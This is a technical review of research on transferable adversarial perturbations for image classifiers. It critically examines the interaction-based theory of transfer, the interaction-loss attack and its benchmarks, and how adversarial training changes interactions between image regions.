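Zhang and colleagues concede that they cannot fully prove the result for perturbations of equal length. Their argument requires the differences between the two perturbations' squared components to have the same order as the eigenvalues, which an uneven gradient can prevent. Weighting each direction by γ² closes the gap. The comparison then depends on whether λ and ([exp(βλ) − 1]/λ)² have a non-negative covariance across directions, and they always do because the second increases with the first. This version doesn't require the eigenvalues to be non-negative.

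### A case with two directions

If two eigenvectors have eigenvalues 2 and 0, the gradient has components (1, 1) along them, and β = 1, then one step gives the perturbation (1, 1). The total interaction is 2 × 1² + 0 × 1² = 2.

Many small steps give (e² − 1)/2 ≈ 3.19 along the curved direction and 1 along the flat one. The total is 2 × 3.19² ≈ 20.4, up from 2. Much of that increase comes from the perturbation's length, which has grown from 1.41 to 3.35. If we shrink it back to 1.41, its components are about 1.35 and 0.42, and the total is 2 × 1.35² ≈ 3.6, so the change of direction alone raises the total from 2 to 3.6.

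These totals do not depend on the eigenvectors' orientation relative to the pixel axes, but the interaction between two different pixels does. If each eigenvector lies along one pixel axis, H₁₂ is zero, so the pixels do not interact under either attack and all of the increase is in the self-terms. If the eigenvectors lie at 45° to the pixel axes, the interaction between the pixels, counted in both directions, rises from 0 to 1.6. At 10° it falls from 0.64 to 0.56. The theorem is correct for δᵀHδ, but it does not guarantee that many-step attacks produce larger interactions between different units, which are what experimenters measure.

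### From balanced predictions to transfer

The results above involve only one network. To connect interactions with transfer, Zhang and colleagues start from 2019 experiments by Cihang Xie and colleagues, in which many-step perturbations transferred worse than one-step ones. If many-step perturbations also interact more, it is natural to hypothesize that more interaction goes with less transfer. Zhang and colleagues' introduction lists the lower transfer of many-step attacks among the things proved, but their evidence for it is those experiments.

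They then propose balance as a common cause, meaning how evenly a network spreads its remaining probability over the wrong classes. Their theorem on balance compares two networks on the same image. Both give the correct class the same probability, at least 0.5, but the second has smaller gaps between successive wrong classes ranked by probability. The theorem also assumes that, in both networks, the pixel gradients of the different classes' logits are at right angles to each other and have the same length. Under these conditions, a one-step perturbation made on the second network has a total interaction no greater than that of one made on the first with the same step size.

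The proof works by writing the total as a constant times

Σ pᵢrᵢ² − (Σ pᵢrᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability of class i, and rᵢ equals pᵢ for a wrong class and pᵢ − 1 for the correct one. With three classes and probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the expression equals 0.154. With 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it equals 0.086, or 44% less. Part of the fall occurs because the balanced network's gradient is shorter, which makes the perturbation smaller. At equal length the fall is 25%.

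Zhang and colleagues support the link from balance to transfer with a verbal argument, not a proof. They call the mathematical analysis of transfer an ill-defined problem, since nobody knows in advance how the source and target models differ, and they make two assumptions about the difference. The first is that networks rely on partly similar features for any given class, without which nothing would transfer. The second is that networks usually differ in which wrong classes they rank second and third, and that these differences in ranking hurt transfer.

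If the source ranks "dog" second for a photograph of a cat, the attack will suppress cat features and strengthen dog features. The stronger dog features do not help against a target that ranks "horse" second. If the source has no clear runner-up, the attack mainly suppresses cat features, which the target also uses. Zhang and colleagues limit this argument to wrong classes that resemble the correct one. They expect exactly uniform probabilities over all classes to harm transfer.

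Even if both assumptions hold, the argument shows only that balance produces both low interaction and good transfer, not that lowering interaction in some other way would improve transfer. The argument also compares different source networks, whereas the correlations the group reports come from different perturbations of the same images on a single source network. That network's predictions on the clean images are the same for every perturbation, so differences in balance cannot explain the correlations.

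### Twelve methods of improving transfer

The central result of the 2022 paper is that twelve existing methods for making perturbations transfer better all reduce total interaction. The support for this varies a good deal, as the table shows. "Total step" means the compared attacks have the same β, and "length" means their perturbations have the same L2 length.

| Method | What it does | Support for lower interaction |
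|---|---|---|
| Momentum (MI) | Combines past gradients with the current one | Proof at equal total step |
| Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) | Looks for perturbations that still work after an opposing change | Proof at equal total step |
| Intermediate level (IL) | Enlarges an earlier perturbation's effect on one layer | Proof at equal length |
| Linear back-propagation (LinBP) | Ignores activation gates when computing gradients | Proof for two classes at equal length |
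| Patch-wise (PI) | Moves excess perturbation to neighbouring pixels | Proof for two classes at equal total step, with extra assumptions |
| Noise averaging (VR) | Averages gradients over noisy copies of the image | Balance theorem, one step only |
| Intrinsic adversarial (IA) | Adjusts the source network before attacking it | Balance theorem, one step only |
| Adversarially trained source | Attacks a network trained to resist attacks | Argument that lower interaction is "more likely" |
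| Skip gradient (SGM) | Reduces the gradient from a ResNet's residual modules | Analogy with dropout |
| GhostNet | Randomly alters the source network at each step | Analogy with SGM and VR |
| Feature distribution (FD) | Attacks small classifiers built on one layer's features | Expectation that small classifiers are more linear |
| Feature importance (FI) | Averages gradients over masked copies of the image | Argument about high-order interactions |

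The momentum proof covers a simplified version of the attack, in which each step uses the plain average of all the gradients so far. In the quadratic model, gradients grow as the attack proceeds, so this average is smaller than the latest gradient. The momentum perturbation is therefore no larger than the ordinary one along any eigenvector, so its total interaction is no larger either.

This leaves open whether momentum reduces interaction or just makes the perturbation smaller. In the case with two directions, the simplified momentum attack gives components of about 1.63 and 1 in the limit of small steps. Its total interaction is 5.3, compared with 20.4 for the ordinary attack. When both perturbations are rescaled to a length of 1.41, the totals are 2.9 and 3.6. Momentum still reduces interaction, but most of the original difference was due to the size of the perturbations.

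Noise averaging needs a different argument, because it has no effect on a quadratic loss. The gradient at x + δ + ξ is g + Hδ + Hξ, and the last term averages to zero over random noise ξ. Zhang and colleagues instead use the predictions, showing under a small-noise approximation that averaging raises probabilities below 0.5 and lowers those above it. On this basis they assume that the averaged predictions are balanced as their theorem requires. But the theorem concerns the gaps between the wrong classes' probabilities, and raising all of these probabilities does not by itself narrow the gaps. The result also covers only a one-step version of the attack.

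The proof for linear back-propagation is valid but reveals little about the method. With two classes and frozen gates, the loss is curved in only one direction, and the gradient points along that direction. The ordinary attack therefore has the largest total interaction possible for its length, and any other perturbation of that length, including one from linear back-propagation or random noise, has an equal or smaller total. Random noise usually transfers very poorly, so low interaction cannot be sufficient for transfer. One-step and many-step attacks also point in the same direction in this setting and have identical totals at equal length, so the setting cannot explain why one transfers better.

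For an adversarially trained source model, Zhang and colleagues expand the training loss on the attacked image as L(x) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ. The last term is half the total interaction, so they think training is likely to reduce the interaction. But training can lower the sum without lowering every term, and the formal proposition states the inequality without qualification.

The reasoning for four methods is less rigorous. SGM weakens gradients from the residual modules, and Zhang and colleagues compare this to dropout, the random removal of units, which the group had earlier shown to reduce interactions. They treat one part of GhostNet as similar to SGM and the other as similar to adding noise. For FD, they expect small two-layer classifiers to be more linear than the deep layers they replace, and so to have less curvature. The argument for FI requires high-order interactions between perturbation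 units to be larger than low-order ones, which conflicts with the quadratic approximation.

### Why the proofs cannot distinguish orders

The right-hand side of Δv(a,b,S) = δ_a·H_ab·δ_b does not contain S, so the interaction between two perturbation units is the same whichever other units are present, and therefore the same at every context order. The Harsanyi dividends of a quadratic loss are zero for any set of more than two units. The theorems that use this expansion are about curvature and do not depend on sorting interactions by order. Order matters only when the expansion includes third or higher derivatives, since third derivatives describe how the presence of one unit changes the interaction between two others.

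The assumption about gates narrows the results further. With frozen gates, the logits are linear, so all of the curvature comes from the last step, in which the softmax function turns logits into probabilities and the loss takes a logarithm. The appendix to the 2022 paper gives the Hessian as

H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ,

where p is the vector of class probabilities and W contains the pixel gradients of the logits. For a network with 1,000 classes, this matrix has at most 999 curved directions among the 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet input. The curvature also nearly vanishes when the network is very confident. None of it reflects features combining inside the network, which is how people usually picture an interaction.

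The interactions therefore depend on the choice of reward. Wang and colleagues' 2020 paper gave earlier versions of the results for many-step, noise-averaged and momentum attacks, using the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit as the reward. With frozen gates, this difference is linear and has zero interactions until a different wrong class has the highest logit. The 2022 paper uses the loss as the reward, which keeps the softmax curvature. In a ReLU network, interactions measured on the logit difference must come from gates switching or from a change in which wrong class has the highest logit. The proofs leave out gate switching and don't specifically address changes in the highest wrong class.

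The second-order expansion of the loss around the clean image can be inaccurate even when a perturbation is tiny in pixel values, because the perturbation can still move the logits far outside the range where the expansion is accurate. A linear two-class classifier gives an example. Let z be the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's, and suppose z is −6 on the clean image, which gives the correct class a probability of 99.75%. An attack made of 256 equal units raises z to 0, where the two classes are equally likely. The loss rises from 0.0025 to 0.69, but the expansion predicts a loss of only 0.06.

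The same classifier's interactions vary with order, even though its logits are plain sums. The interaction between two units is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either class given the context units. This product is about 0.0025 at the lowest order, when no other units are present, and 0.25 at the highest, when nearly all are, so the interaction is a hundred times larger at the highest order. If each unit were twice as strong and the attack raised z to +6, the interaction would peak at the middle order and fall back to its starting value at the highest. In this example, how the interaction varies with order depends on the loss function and on how far the attack raises z.

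This example bears on a separate claim by Zhang and colleagues that high-order interactions between perturbation units are much larger than low-order ones, account for most of the attack's effect, and transfer less well. They present the size claim as proved and the transfer claim as a finding. The size claim cannot hold under the second-order expansion. If interactions are equal at all orders, the weights in the decomposition give the lower half of the orders about three quarters of the interactions' total contribution. Yet they explicitly assume the expansion for all twelve methods, including FI, the argument for which depends on high orders dominating.

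A proof of that dominance would have to keep at least the third derivatives. It would also have to separate joint effects inside the network from the curvature of the loss, since a classifier with no joint effects can still produce a hundredfold rise. The theorems about curvature give no reason to expect high orders in particular to transfer worse, so that part of the claim depends on experiments.

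## Transfer experiments

The proofs connect interaction with curvature, but the connection between interaction and transfer is supported only by experiments. Wang, Ren and colleagues ran the first experiments for the 2020 paper that introduced the claim. They tested whether interaction and transfer were correlated, then penalized interaction in the attack and checked whether the perturbations transferred better.

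### Interaction and transfer across attack settings

The hypothesis came from many-step attacks, but the theorem about them does not determine the interactions between different units. Wang and colleagues measured interactions between grid cells in ImageNet photographs, with the perturbations scaled to the same size. Many-step perturbations tended to have larger interactions than one-step perturbations. They also had larger interactions than Gaussian noise.

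The correlation experiment used four classifiers: ResNet-34, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. Wang and colleagues tested perturbations from each ResNet on the DenseNets and perturbations from each DenseNet on the ResNets. The attack maximised

L(x + δ) − c · ‖δ‖ₚᵖ,

where the second term discourages large perturbations. They varied the weight c and set the exponent p to 2 or 5, which gave a range of perturbations for each photograph. Larger perturbations generally have larger interactions, so every attack stopped at the same L2 length.

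For each setting, they computed the average interaction on the source model and the average effect on the target model, and found that the two were negatively correlated. Zhang and colleagues, who describe the same experiment with 50 photographs, call the correlation strong.

Each data point is one setting of c and p, averaged over all the photographs. Interaction and transfer can correlate strongly across these averages even if interaction hardly predicts transfer for any one photograph. The settings are also not independent trials. For a given p, they differ only in c, so any other quantity that changes steadily with c will also correlate with transfer.

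One such thing is how thoroughly the attack optimises the perturbation. In the quadratic model used for the proofs, a heavier L2 penalty slows the perturbation's growth, so the perturbation takes longer to reach the fixed length and tilts further toward the directions of high curvature by then. Raising c in the runs with p = 2 may therefore have much the same effect as adding steps. If so, the correlation partly repeats the observation about many-step attacks that suggested it.

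Wang and colleagues equalised the length of the perturbations but not their success on the source model. Interactions contribute to that success, so the perturbations with larger interactions were probably also more effective on the source model. Wang and colleagues interpret large interactions as a sign of overfitting to the source, and the correlation may reflect overfitting in general. All four networks are convolutional, so the result may not extend to vision transformers.

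### What the interaction loss penalises

A correlation cannot establish that reducing interaction would improve transfer. To test that, Wang and colleagues added an interaction loss to the attack, which then maximised

L(x + δ) − λ · (average of I(i,j) over all pairs of perturbation units),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Computing the average directly would mean evaluating every pair in every context. They proved a shortcut:

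average of I(i,j) = 1/(n − 1) · average over i of [ v(N) − v(N∖{i}) − v({i}) + v(∅) ].

The shortcut works because the intermediate orders cancel. As in the decomposition of the output, the average of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) over the partners j is φ⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾(i) − φ⁽ᵐ⁾(i). Adding these differences from order 0 to order n − 2 leaves φ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾(i) − φ⁽⁰⁾(i), which is unit i's contribution when all the others are present minus its contribution alone.

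The formula gives the equally weighted average over all orders, although it contains only empty, single-unit, nearly full and full sets. Suppose a perturbation has three interchangeable units, and its success is 0 with none of them, 1 with one, 4 with two and 5 with all three. Any two units have an interaction of 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2 at order 0 and 5 − 4 − 4 + 1 = −2 at order 1. These average to zero, and the formula gives the same result, 5 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 0. The penalty would therefore be the same as for a perturbation with no interactions. Because the penalty cannot single out high-order interactions, better transfer under the interaction loss is not evidence that high orders in particular are harmful.

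Even with the shortcut, working with single pixels required too much computation, so Wang and colleagues divided the image into 16 × 16 grid cells. They replaced the single unit i with a random group B of 32 cells and averaged over 32 such groups. They also dropped the constant 1/(n − 1).

The experiments compute the loss with random groups of cells, which puts much less emphasis on joint effects among many cells than the exact average would. The exact formula weights each Harsanyi dividend in proportion to the number of cells in its set, so a dividend that needs all 256 cells gets 128 times the weight of one that needs a pair. The group version counts a dividend only when the group B contains some but not all of its cells. A random group splits a pair about 22% of the time and a very large set almost always, which reduces the ratio from 128 to less than 5.

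There is also a simpler way to read the loss. Suppose the attack's main loss is the same score difference v that defines the interactions, and λ is 1, the value Wang and colleagues used for ResNets. The full objective is then

v(N) − average over B of [ v(N) − v(N∖B) − v(B) + v(∅) ] = average over B of [ v(N∖B) + v(B) ] − v(∅).

The term for the whole perturbation cancels, so the attack optimizes random parts of the perturbation to succeed on their own. With another main loss, such as cross-entropy, or another λ, the cancellation is not exact, but the objective still rewards parts that work without the rest.

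### Results with the interaction loss

Wang and colleagues made perturbations on six source networks and on an ensemble of three, then tested them on seven target networks. The main experiments used photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 100 steps and an L-infinity limit of 16/255. The baseline was ordinary PGD. The success rate is the share of photographs that the target misclassifies.

An attack's success on a target can peak partway through and then decline, as they found with the momentum method, so comparing methods at the last step would penalise those that peak early. For each photograph, they instead used the step at which the attack had fooled the target on the largest share of the other photographs. This leave-one-out rule is fair to all the methods, but it relies on the target's outputs, so the success rates are closer to a best case than to what an attacker with no access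 to the target could expect.

For single source networks, the interaction loss increased the success rate in all 39 source–target pairs, by about 20 percentage points on average. The table shows some of the results, including the largest and smallest of these gains and the two cases in which the success rate fell.

| Source | Target | PGD | With interaction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Inception-v4 | 24.2% | 54.2% |
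| ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | 59.6% | 85.1% |
| DenseNet-201 | Inception-v4 | 37.6% | 63.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 | 88.6% | 95.3% |
| Ensemble | Inception-v4 | 60.5% | 78.0% |
| Ensemble | DenseNet-201 | 96.8% | 94.0% |
| Ensemble | ResNet-152 | 99.9% | 94.1% |

The ensemble consists of ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. The attack had direct access to ResNet-152, so the fall in success there suggests that the penalty somewhat reduces success on source models, not that transfer failed. DenseNet-201 is outside the ensemble, so it does test transfer, though it is closely related to DenseNet-121.

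Success also rose with the weight λ in tests on two source networks. This is better evidence than the correlation, because Wang and colleagues changed the attack's objective and saw a large and consistent effect. But the interaction loss also brings in the gradients of many partial perturbations at every step, and those might improve transfer for a reason unrelated to interaction.

They also tested perturbations from ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on three targets that had undergone a form of adversarial training. Success rates were lower, but the interaction loss still raised them, in one case from 9.8% to 29.8%. An existing method designed for such targets, which makes the perturbation less sensitive to small shifts of the image, did better than the interaction loss in four of the six comparisons. Combining the two methods did better than either alone in all six.

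### Comparison with other attacks

Wang and colleagues measured the average interaction for two of the twelve methods covered by the later proofs, the skip gradient method (SGM) and noise averaging (VR). The next table gives the average interaction on the source model, followed by the mean success rate, calculated from their results for individual targets. The mean covers seven targets for ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 and six for the other two sources.

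| Source | PGD | SGM | VR | Interaction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.422; 44% | −0.012; 74% | 0.097; 70% | 69% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.926; 39% | 0.037; 72% | 0.270; 73% | 61% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.909; 53% | 0.395; 77% | 0.242; 83% | 74% |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.784; 51% | 0.308; 79% | 0.137; 80% | 69% |

On every source model, SGM and VR have much lower interactions than PGD and transfer much better. Between SGM and VR, the method with lower interaction transfers clearly better from ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, and the two are within a point of each other on the remaining sources. This supports the claim more convincingly than the correlation across values of c, because SGM and VR are separate algorithms and neither was designed to reduce interaction.

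Lower interaction does not go with better transfer when different source networks are compared. PGD perturbations interact about half as much on ResNet-34 as on DenseNet-121, yet the ResNet-34 perturbations transfer less well to the same seven targets. Networks differ in the scale of their scores, so raw interaction values may not be comparable between them.

The last column is harder to reconcile with the claim. The interaction loss alone has a lower mean success rate than SGM or VR on every source, although a direct penalty should reduce interactions the most and therefore transfer best. Wang and colleagues show maps in which the loss makes interactions between neighbouring cells more negative, but they leave it out of their comparison of average interactions. Either the penalty reduces the average less than SGM and VR do, or something besides interaction contributes to their advantage.

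Adding the interaction loss to SGM raised the success rate in 24 of 26 source–target pairs. With DenseNet-201 as the source and Inception-ResNet-v2 as the target, for example, it rose from 68.2% to 81.2%. In the other two pairs it fell from 98.5% to 94.3% and from 93.5% to 91.1%, again on targets that the attack already fooled almost every time. Combining the interaction loss with SGM, VR and momentum gave the best results, but the published comparison doesn't include that combination without the interaction loss, so it is unclear how much the loss contributed.

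### Perturbations made from interaction alone

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues made perturbations on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 using only the interaction loss, without the classification loss. As a control, they used noise that randomly moved every pixel value up or down by the full 16/255. The interaction-only perturbations transferred moderately well to the seven targets. The authors suggest that these perturbations weaken most of the interactions in the network and so damage the patterns it uses to recognise the image.

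This result is less striking because the interaction loss uses the correct label, through the dependence of the reward v on the correct-class score. The loss decreases as v(B) and v(N∖B) increase, which happens when parts of the perturbation push the model toward a wrong answer. It also increases with v(N), and these effects cancel for a small perturbation on a nearly linear model. Beyond that range, minimising the loss favours perturbations whose parts already do most of the damage, so that adding the rest contributes little. Some transfer is unsurprising for such perturbations, and the experiment does not separate damage to interactions from an ordinary attack on the class scores.

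A different control would be to define v using a class that is neither the correct one nor a likely mistake, minimise interactions for that class, and test whether the perturbation still fools other models. If it did, general damage to interactions would be a more plausible explanation.

Zhang and colleagues also revised some earlier methods to remove steps that they argued can occasionally increase interactions. They report that transfer usually improved further. This is a stronger test of the claim than explaining methods already known to work, because a wrong account of transfer could easily have led them to remove something useful. It does not distinguish interaction from curvature, though, since someone trying to reduce curvature would have had reason to make the same revisions.

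### Independent benchmarks

Other groups have since tested the interaction loss alongside other methods. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) implemented more than 30 methods and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. They used each of ten networks in turn as the source and the others as targets. The networks included convolutional networks, vision transformers and one network of another type. They measured the targets' accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

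Li and colleagues noticed that the interaction loss requires many more gradient calculations per step than a basic attack, and that it calculates them on perturbations with some patches removed. Any method might benefit from that, so they built a control that dropped random patches of the perturbation and averaged the gradients. It used the same number of gradient calculations per step as the interaction loss but had no interaction penalty. Averaged over all the source models, the control reduced the target models' accuracy more than the interaction loss did. Two other methods that average gradients over altered inputs also did worse than their matched controls. Li and colleagues concluded that the altered inputs and the averaging may account for most of the benefit of all three methods.

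This is the most important result against the interaction loss as a technique. It is less damaging to the claim about interactions, because the two methods are more similar than they first appear. With λ = 1 and matching losses, the interaction loss is itself an attack that uses random parts of the perturbation. The control drops patches and averages the gradients, which encourages each part to work without the others and so probably reduces interactions too. Li and colleagues compared accuracy but did not report interactions, so their result fits two explanations. Low interaction may help, with the control achieving it more efficiently, or averaging may help for a separate reason, with low interaction as a by-product. Measuring the interactions in the control's perturbations would help to decide between them.

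Patch dropping did help. Li and colleagues searched combinations of optimisers and input alterations, and the best one included patch dropping, random noise, resizing, shifting and a form of momentum. The target models' average accuracy was 42.4% against this combination and 91.6% against a basic iterative attack. Many methods that had seemed to improve the basic attack improved this stronger one little or not at all.

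A more recent benchmark gives a lower estimate of how much the interaction loss contributes. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred attacks and tested many of them under the same settings. They made perturbations on ResNet-50 for 1,000 images, with ten steps and a limit of 16/255, and averaged the success rates over eight ordinary networks (including ResNet-50 itself) and five defences.

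The momentum attack alone had an average success rate of 38.3%. The benchmark normally adds methods that change the attack's objective to momentum, and the interaction loss scored about the same as momentum alone. About three quarters of the other methods that change the objective scored higher, and the best reached 71.6%. The best method that transforms the input averaged 91.2%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the original gains. In the 2020 experiments, the interaction loss without momentum beat the momentum attack in 25 of 26 source–target pairs, often by more than ten points. The later benchmark used a different source network, a tenth as many steps and no leave-one-out choice of step, and its implementation may also differ in ways that affect the result. The benchmark does not show which of these differences matter, but the large improvements in the first paper do not seem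 to hold under different settings.

The interaction loss is therefore no longer competitive as an attack. The ranking matters less for the claim about interactions, because the methods that now lead may reduce interactions more effectively than a direct penalty does. Several of the strongest gradient-based attacks search for flat regions of the loss, which would be consistent with this. Transfer also depends on the source model. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found across 36 models that perturbations transfer better when they come from adversarially trained networks. Neither benchmark measures interaction, so they can't show whether the negative correlation extends to current attacks.

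### Transfer and context order

Wang and colleagues averaged over all context orders in their experiments, so their results don't settle Zhang and colleagues' later suggestion that high-order interactions transfer less well than low-order ones. Sumiyasu and colleagues sorted interactions by order in a transfer test, but they used the input game, not the perturbation game.

They made adversarial versions of photographs using ResNet-18 and, separately, Swin-T, a vision transformer. At each order, they calculated the average interaction for every attacked image and split the images at the median into a high half and a low half. They then compared how often the two halves fooled five models: the two source networks, AlexNet, ShuffleNet and MobileNet.

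For attacks on ResNet-18, the half of the images with stronger interactions transferred increasingly well as the order rose, so images with stronger high-order interactions transferred better. The trend was reversed for attacks on Swin-T. Sumiyasu and colleagues compare this to an earlier finding that attacks on convolutional networks mostly alter fine detail, while those on vision transformers mostly alter coarser structure.

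The ResNet-18 result need not contradict the claim that interaction hurts transfer, because the two experiments measure different things. In the input game, the reward is the model's support for the correct class. Attacks on ResNet-18 push high-order interactions strongly below zero, so a higher value usually means a less negative one, where the patches hinder the correct answer less. In the perturbation game, a high value means that parts of the perturbation help each other to cause an error. The same attacked image can have a high value in one game and a low value in the other.

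The comparisons also differ in design. Wang and colleagues compared different perturbations of the same photographs, while Sumiyasu and colleagues compared different photographs under the same attack. Some photographs are easier than others to push into a wrong class on any model. If the easy and hard photographs also differ in their interactions, a split at the median will partly separate the two groups.

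Each source had only fifty photographs, 25 in each half. If each half fools a target about half the time, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 20 points at any one order. A smooth trend across orders adds less support than it seems to, because every point on the curve comes from the same fifty photographs. A larger test could use several perturbations of equal length for each photograph to measure interactions between perturbation units at each order and compare how well perturbations of the same photograph transfer. This would test the suggestion about high orders directly and remove the effect of differences between photographs.

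## Interactions inside adversarially trained networks

If attacks work mainly through high-order interactions, training a network to resist attacks should change those interactions. Ren and colleagues checked this by repeating their measurements on adversarially trained versions of the same ImageNet networks, which Hadi Salman and colleagues released in 2020.

### Where attacks act in trained networks

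Attacks on adversarially trained networks still changed high-order interactions the most, but by a smaller margin than in standard networks. Orders 0.9n and 0.95n accounted for 30% of the raw change in the adversarially trained ResNet-18, compared with 60% in the standard one. The five lowest orders measured (up to 0.5n) accounted for 27%, compared with 5% in the standard one.

The next table compares the two networks. The weighted columns are calculated as in the earlier table, so each network's largest value is 1.

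| Context order | Raw share, standard | Raw share, trained | Weighted, standard | Weighted, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.3n | 0.8% | 5.5% | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| 0.4n | 1.4% | 8.2% | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.5n | 2.1% | 9.5% | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 0.7n | 6.6% | 10.0% | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 0.9n | 21.9% | 14.4% | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 0.95n | 38.3% | 16.0% | 0.84 | 0.15 |

The raw change, which Ren and colleagues call ΔI, rises toward the highest orders in both the standard and the adversarially trained network, and they acknowledge in their supplement that the two kinds of network look similar on this measure. The weighted change, ΔJ, separates them because the weights shrink the highest orders to a few percent of their raw size. With this weighting, the adversarially trained network's curve peaks at 0.4n. Slightly more than half of its weighted change lies below 0.5n, compared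 with about a quarter for the standard network, based on interpolation between the sampled orders.

Larger contexts contain more perturbed patches, which could by itself make interactions change more at high orders. Between orders 0.1n and 0.95n, the number of perturbed patches in the context grows about ninefold, while the change in interactions grows tenfold in the adversarially trained ResNet-18 and more than a hundredfold in the standard one. So the amount of perturbation in the context could explain most of the rise in the trained network. Whatever amplifies the perturbation at high orders in standard networks seems to be much weaker after adversarial training.

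These shares come from absolute changes, so a rise counts the same as a fall. This matters at low orders, where Ren and colleagues report that attacks increased interactions in a few cases. They also made every attack have the same effect on the logits. An attack needs a larger perturbation to produce that effect in a more resistant network, so the two columns probably differ in perturbation size as well as in the network.

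Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in a ResNet-50 trained for randomized smoothing, a defence that trains a network on images with random noise and classifies each image by a vote over noisy copies of it. Attacks changed the network's high-order interactions most, but low orders again accounted for more of the effect on the output. The shift toward low orders therefore doesn't require training on adversarial examples.

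### Whether interactions agree across contexts

To explain the shift, Ren and colleagues introduced a measure they call disentanglement. For one pair of regions in one image, it is

D⁽ᵐ⁾ = |average of Δv(i,j,S)| / average of |Δv(i,j,S)|,

with both averages taken over contexts S of size m. They then average the ratio over pairs and images. If a pair's Δv is +1, +1 and +1 in three contexts, the ratio is 1. If the values are +1, −1 and +1, the average is 1/3 and the average size is 1, so the ratio is 1/3. A high value means that two regions affect the class score in the same direction whatever else is visible.

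The adversarially trained networks scored higher than the standard ones, especially at low orders. Ren and colleagues conclude that low-order interactions in adversarially trained networks carry more category-specific information. In their example, a photograph of a red-breasted merganser (a kind of duck), interactions within the blue water might support many classes, while those within the bird's head support only this one.

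But D⁽ᵐ⁾ uses the score of only one class. Two patches of water could raise the score for "merganser" in every context, and do the same for every other water bird. Their D⁽ᵐ⁾ would be 1, even though they don't help tell those birds apart. D⁽ᵐ⁾ is also 1 for patches that always lower the score and for patches whose effect is consistent but tiny.

The measure also depends on order for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose a pair of regions has a Harsanyi dividend of 1, and the pair together with one particular third region has a dividend of −2. Then Δv is 1 when the third region is masked and −1 when it is visible. At order 0.1n the third region is visible in about a tenth of the contexts, so D⁽ᵐ⁾ is about 0.8. It falls to about 0 at 0.5n and returns to about 0.8 at 0.9n, although the function is the same throughout. At order 0 the only context is the empty one, so D⁽ᵐ⁾ is 1 for every network.

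A higher score at low orders could therefore mean only that pairs of patches depend less on their surroundings in adversarially trained networks. That would be a difference in simplicity, and it need not involve categories.

D⁽ᵐ⁾ does not measure robustness, because its definition does not involve perturbations. For example, if two regions have a pure pair effect of 2, their ratio is 1 at every order. The ratio is still 1 if an attack changes the effect to −1.

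### Why low-order features might protect high-order ones

Ren and colleagues describe low-order interactions as usually local and high-order ones as usually global, and argue that networks build high-order interactions from low-order ones. In their example of a peacock in a garden, a trained network's low-order interactions represent the bird's body and the greenery. To make the network answer "bicycle", an attacker has to build a large bicycle pattern, and the peacock's local patterns are poorly suited to this. The attacker must therefore change the low-order interactions themselves, which would account for the shift in ΔJ.

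The argument holds only if high-order effects depend on low-order ones, which the definitions don't require. In the earlier worked example, the attack added a four-region effect without changing the pair effect. Such a dependence is still plausible, because networks compute complex features from simpler ones in earlier layers. But an interaction between image patches is a property of the whole network's output, so it doesn't show which internal features the network combined.

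One could test the explanation within a single network. If it is right, images whose low-order interactions agree most across contexts should need larger perturbations before their high-order interactions change. Ren and colleagues compare averages between networks, which also differ in many other ways.

### Restoring attacked images

Another difference concerns undoing an attack. Ren and colleagues attacked photographs with ten PGD steps of 2/255 and a perturbation limit of 16/255, then ran the same procedure from the attacked image toward the correct label. They call an example recoverable if the second run brings the image closer to the original photograph.

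For the standard ResNet-18, the attacked images were an average L2 distance of 9.72 from the originals, and attempted recovery increased this distance to 13.57. For the adversarially trained ResNet-18, recovery reduced the distance from 18.69 to 11.45. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 behaved similarly, although the recovered images for the two versions of DenseNet-161 were almost equally far from the originals (13.51 for the standard version and 13.26 for the trained one). The trained networks' examples are easier to restore in the sense that recovery undoes part of the attack, but their perturbations are also larger to begin with.

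Ren and colleagues attribute this to the trained networks' emphasis on low-order interactions, which they say are less affected by perturbations because their contexts are smaller. The distances suggest a simpler explanation. A photograph has 150,528 pixel values, and each step moves every value by 2/255. If the direction at each pixel were random at every step, the distance would be about 9.6 after ten steps and about 13.6 after ten more. The distances for all three standard networks are within 0.2 of these figures. On these networks, the gradient's signs seem to change almost at random from step to step, so the recovery ends up somewhere new.

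On the trained networks, the attack covered more than three quarters of the maximum distance the limit allows (about 24.3), so its successive steps must mostly have pointed in similar directions. If the gradient keeps roughly the same direction over the whole perturbation, following it back toward the correct label retraces much of the path. In the quadratic model used for the transfer proofs, such a steady gradient direction corresponds to low curvature. Low curvature may well go with weak interactions between perturbation units, but the recovery experiment gives no information about context order in the input game.

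### Local shapes or global shape

Earlier work had concluded that adversarial training leads networks to learn about shape. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) used style transfer to replace the textures in photographs, then tested networks on the results. Of the Tiny ImageNet photographs that each network had originally classified correctly, a standard ResNet-18 still recognised 7% after the change, while ResNet-18s trained against PGD recognised 18% to 21%.

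Zhang and Zhu also cut images into squares and shuffled the squares, which keeps most of the texture but destroys the overall shape. Performance fell more for the adversarially trained networks than for standard ones. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports the same result for ResNet-50s on small photographs and concludes that adversarially trained models rely on global structure.

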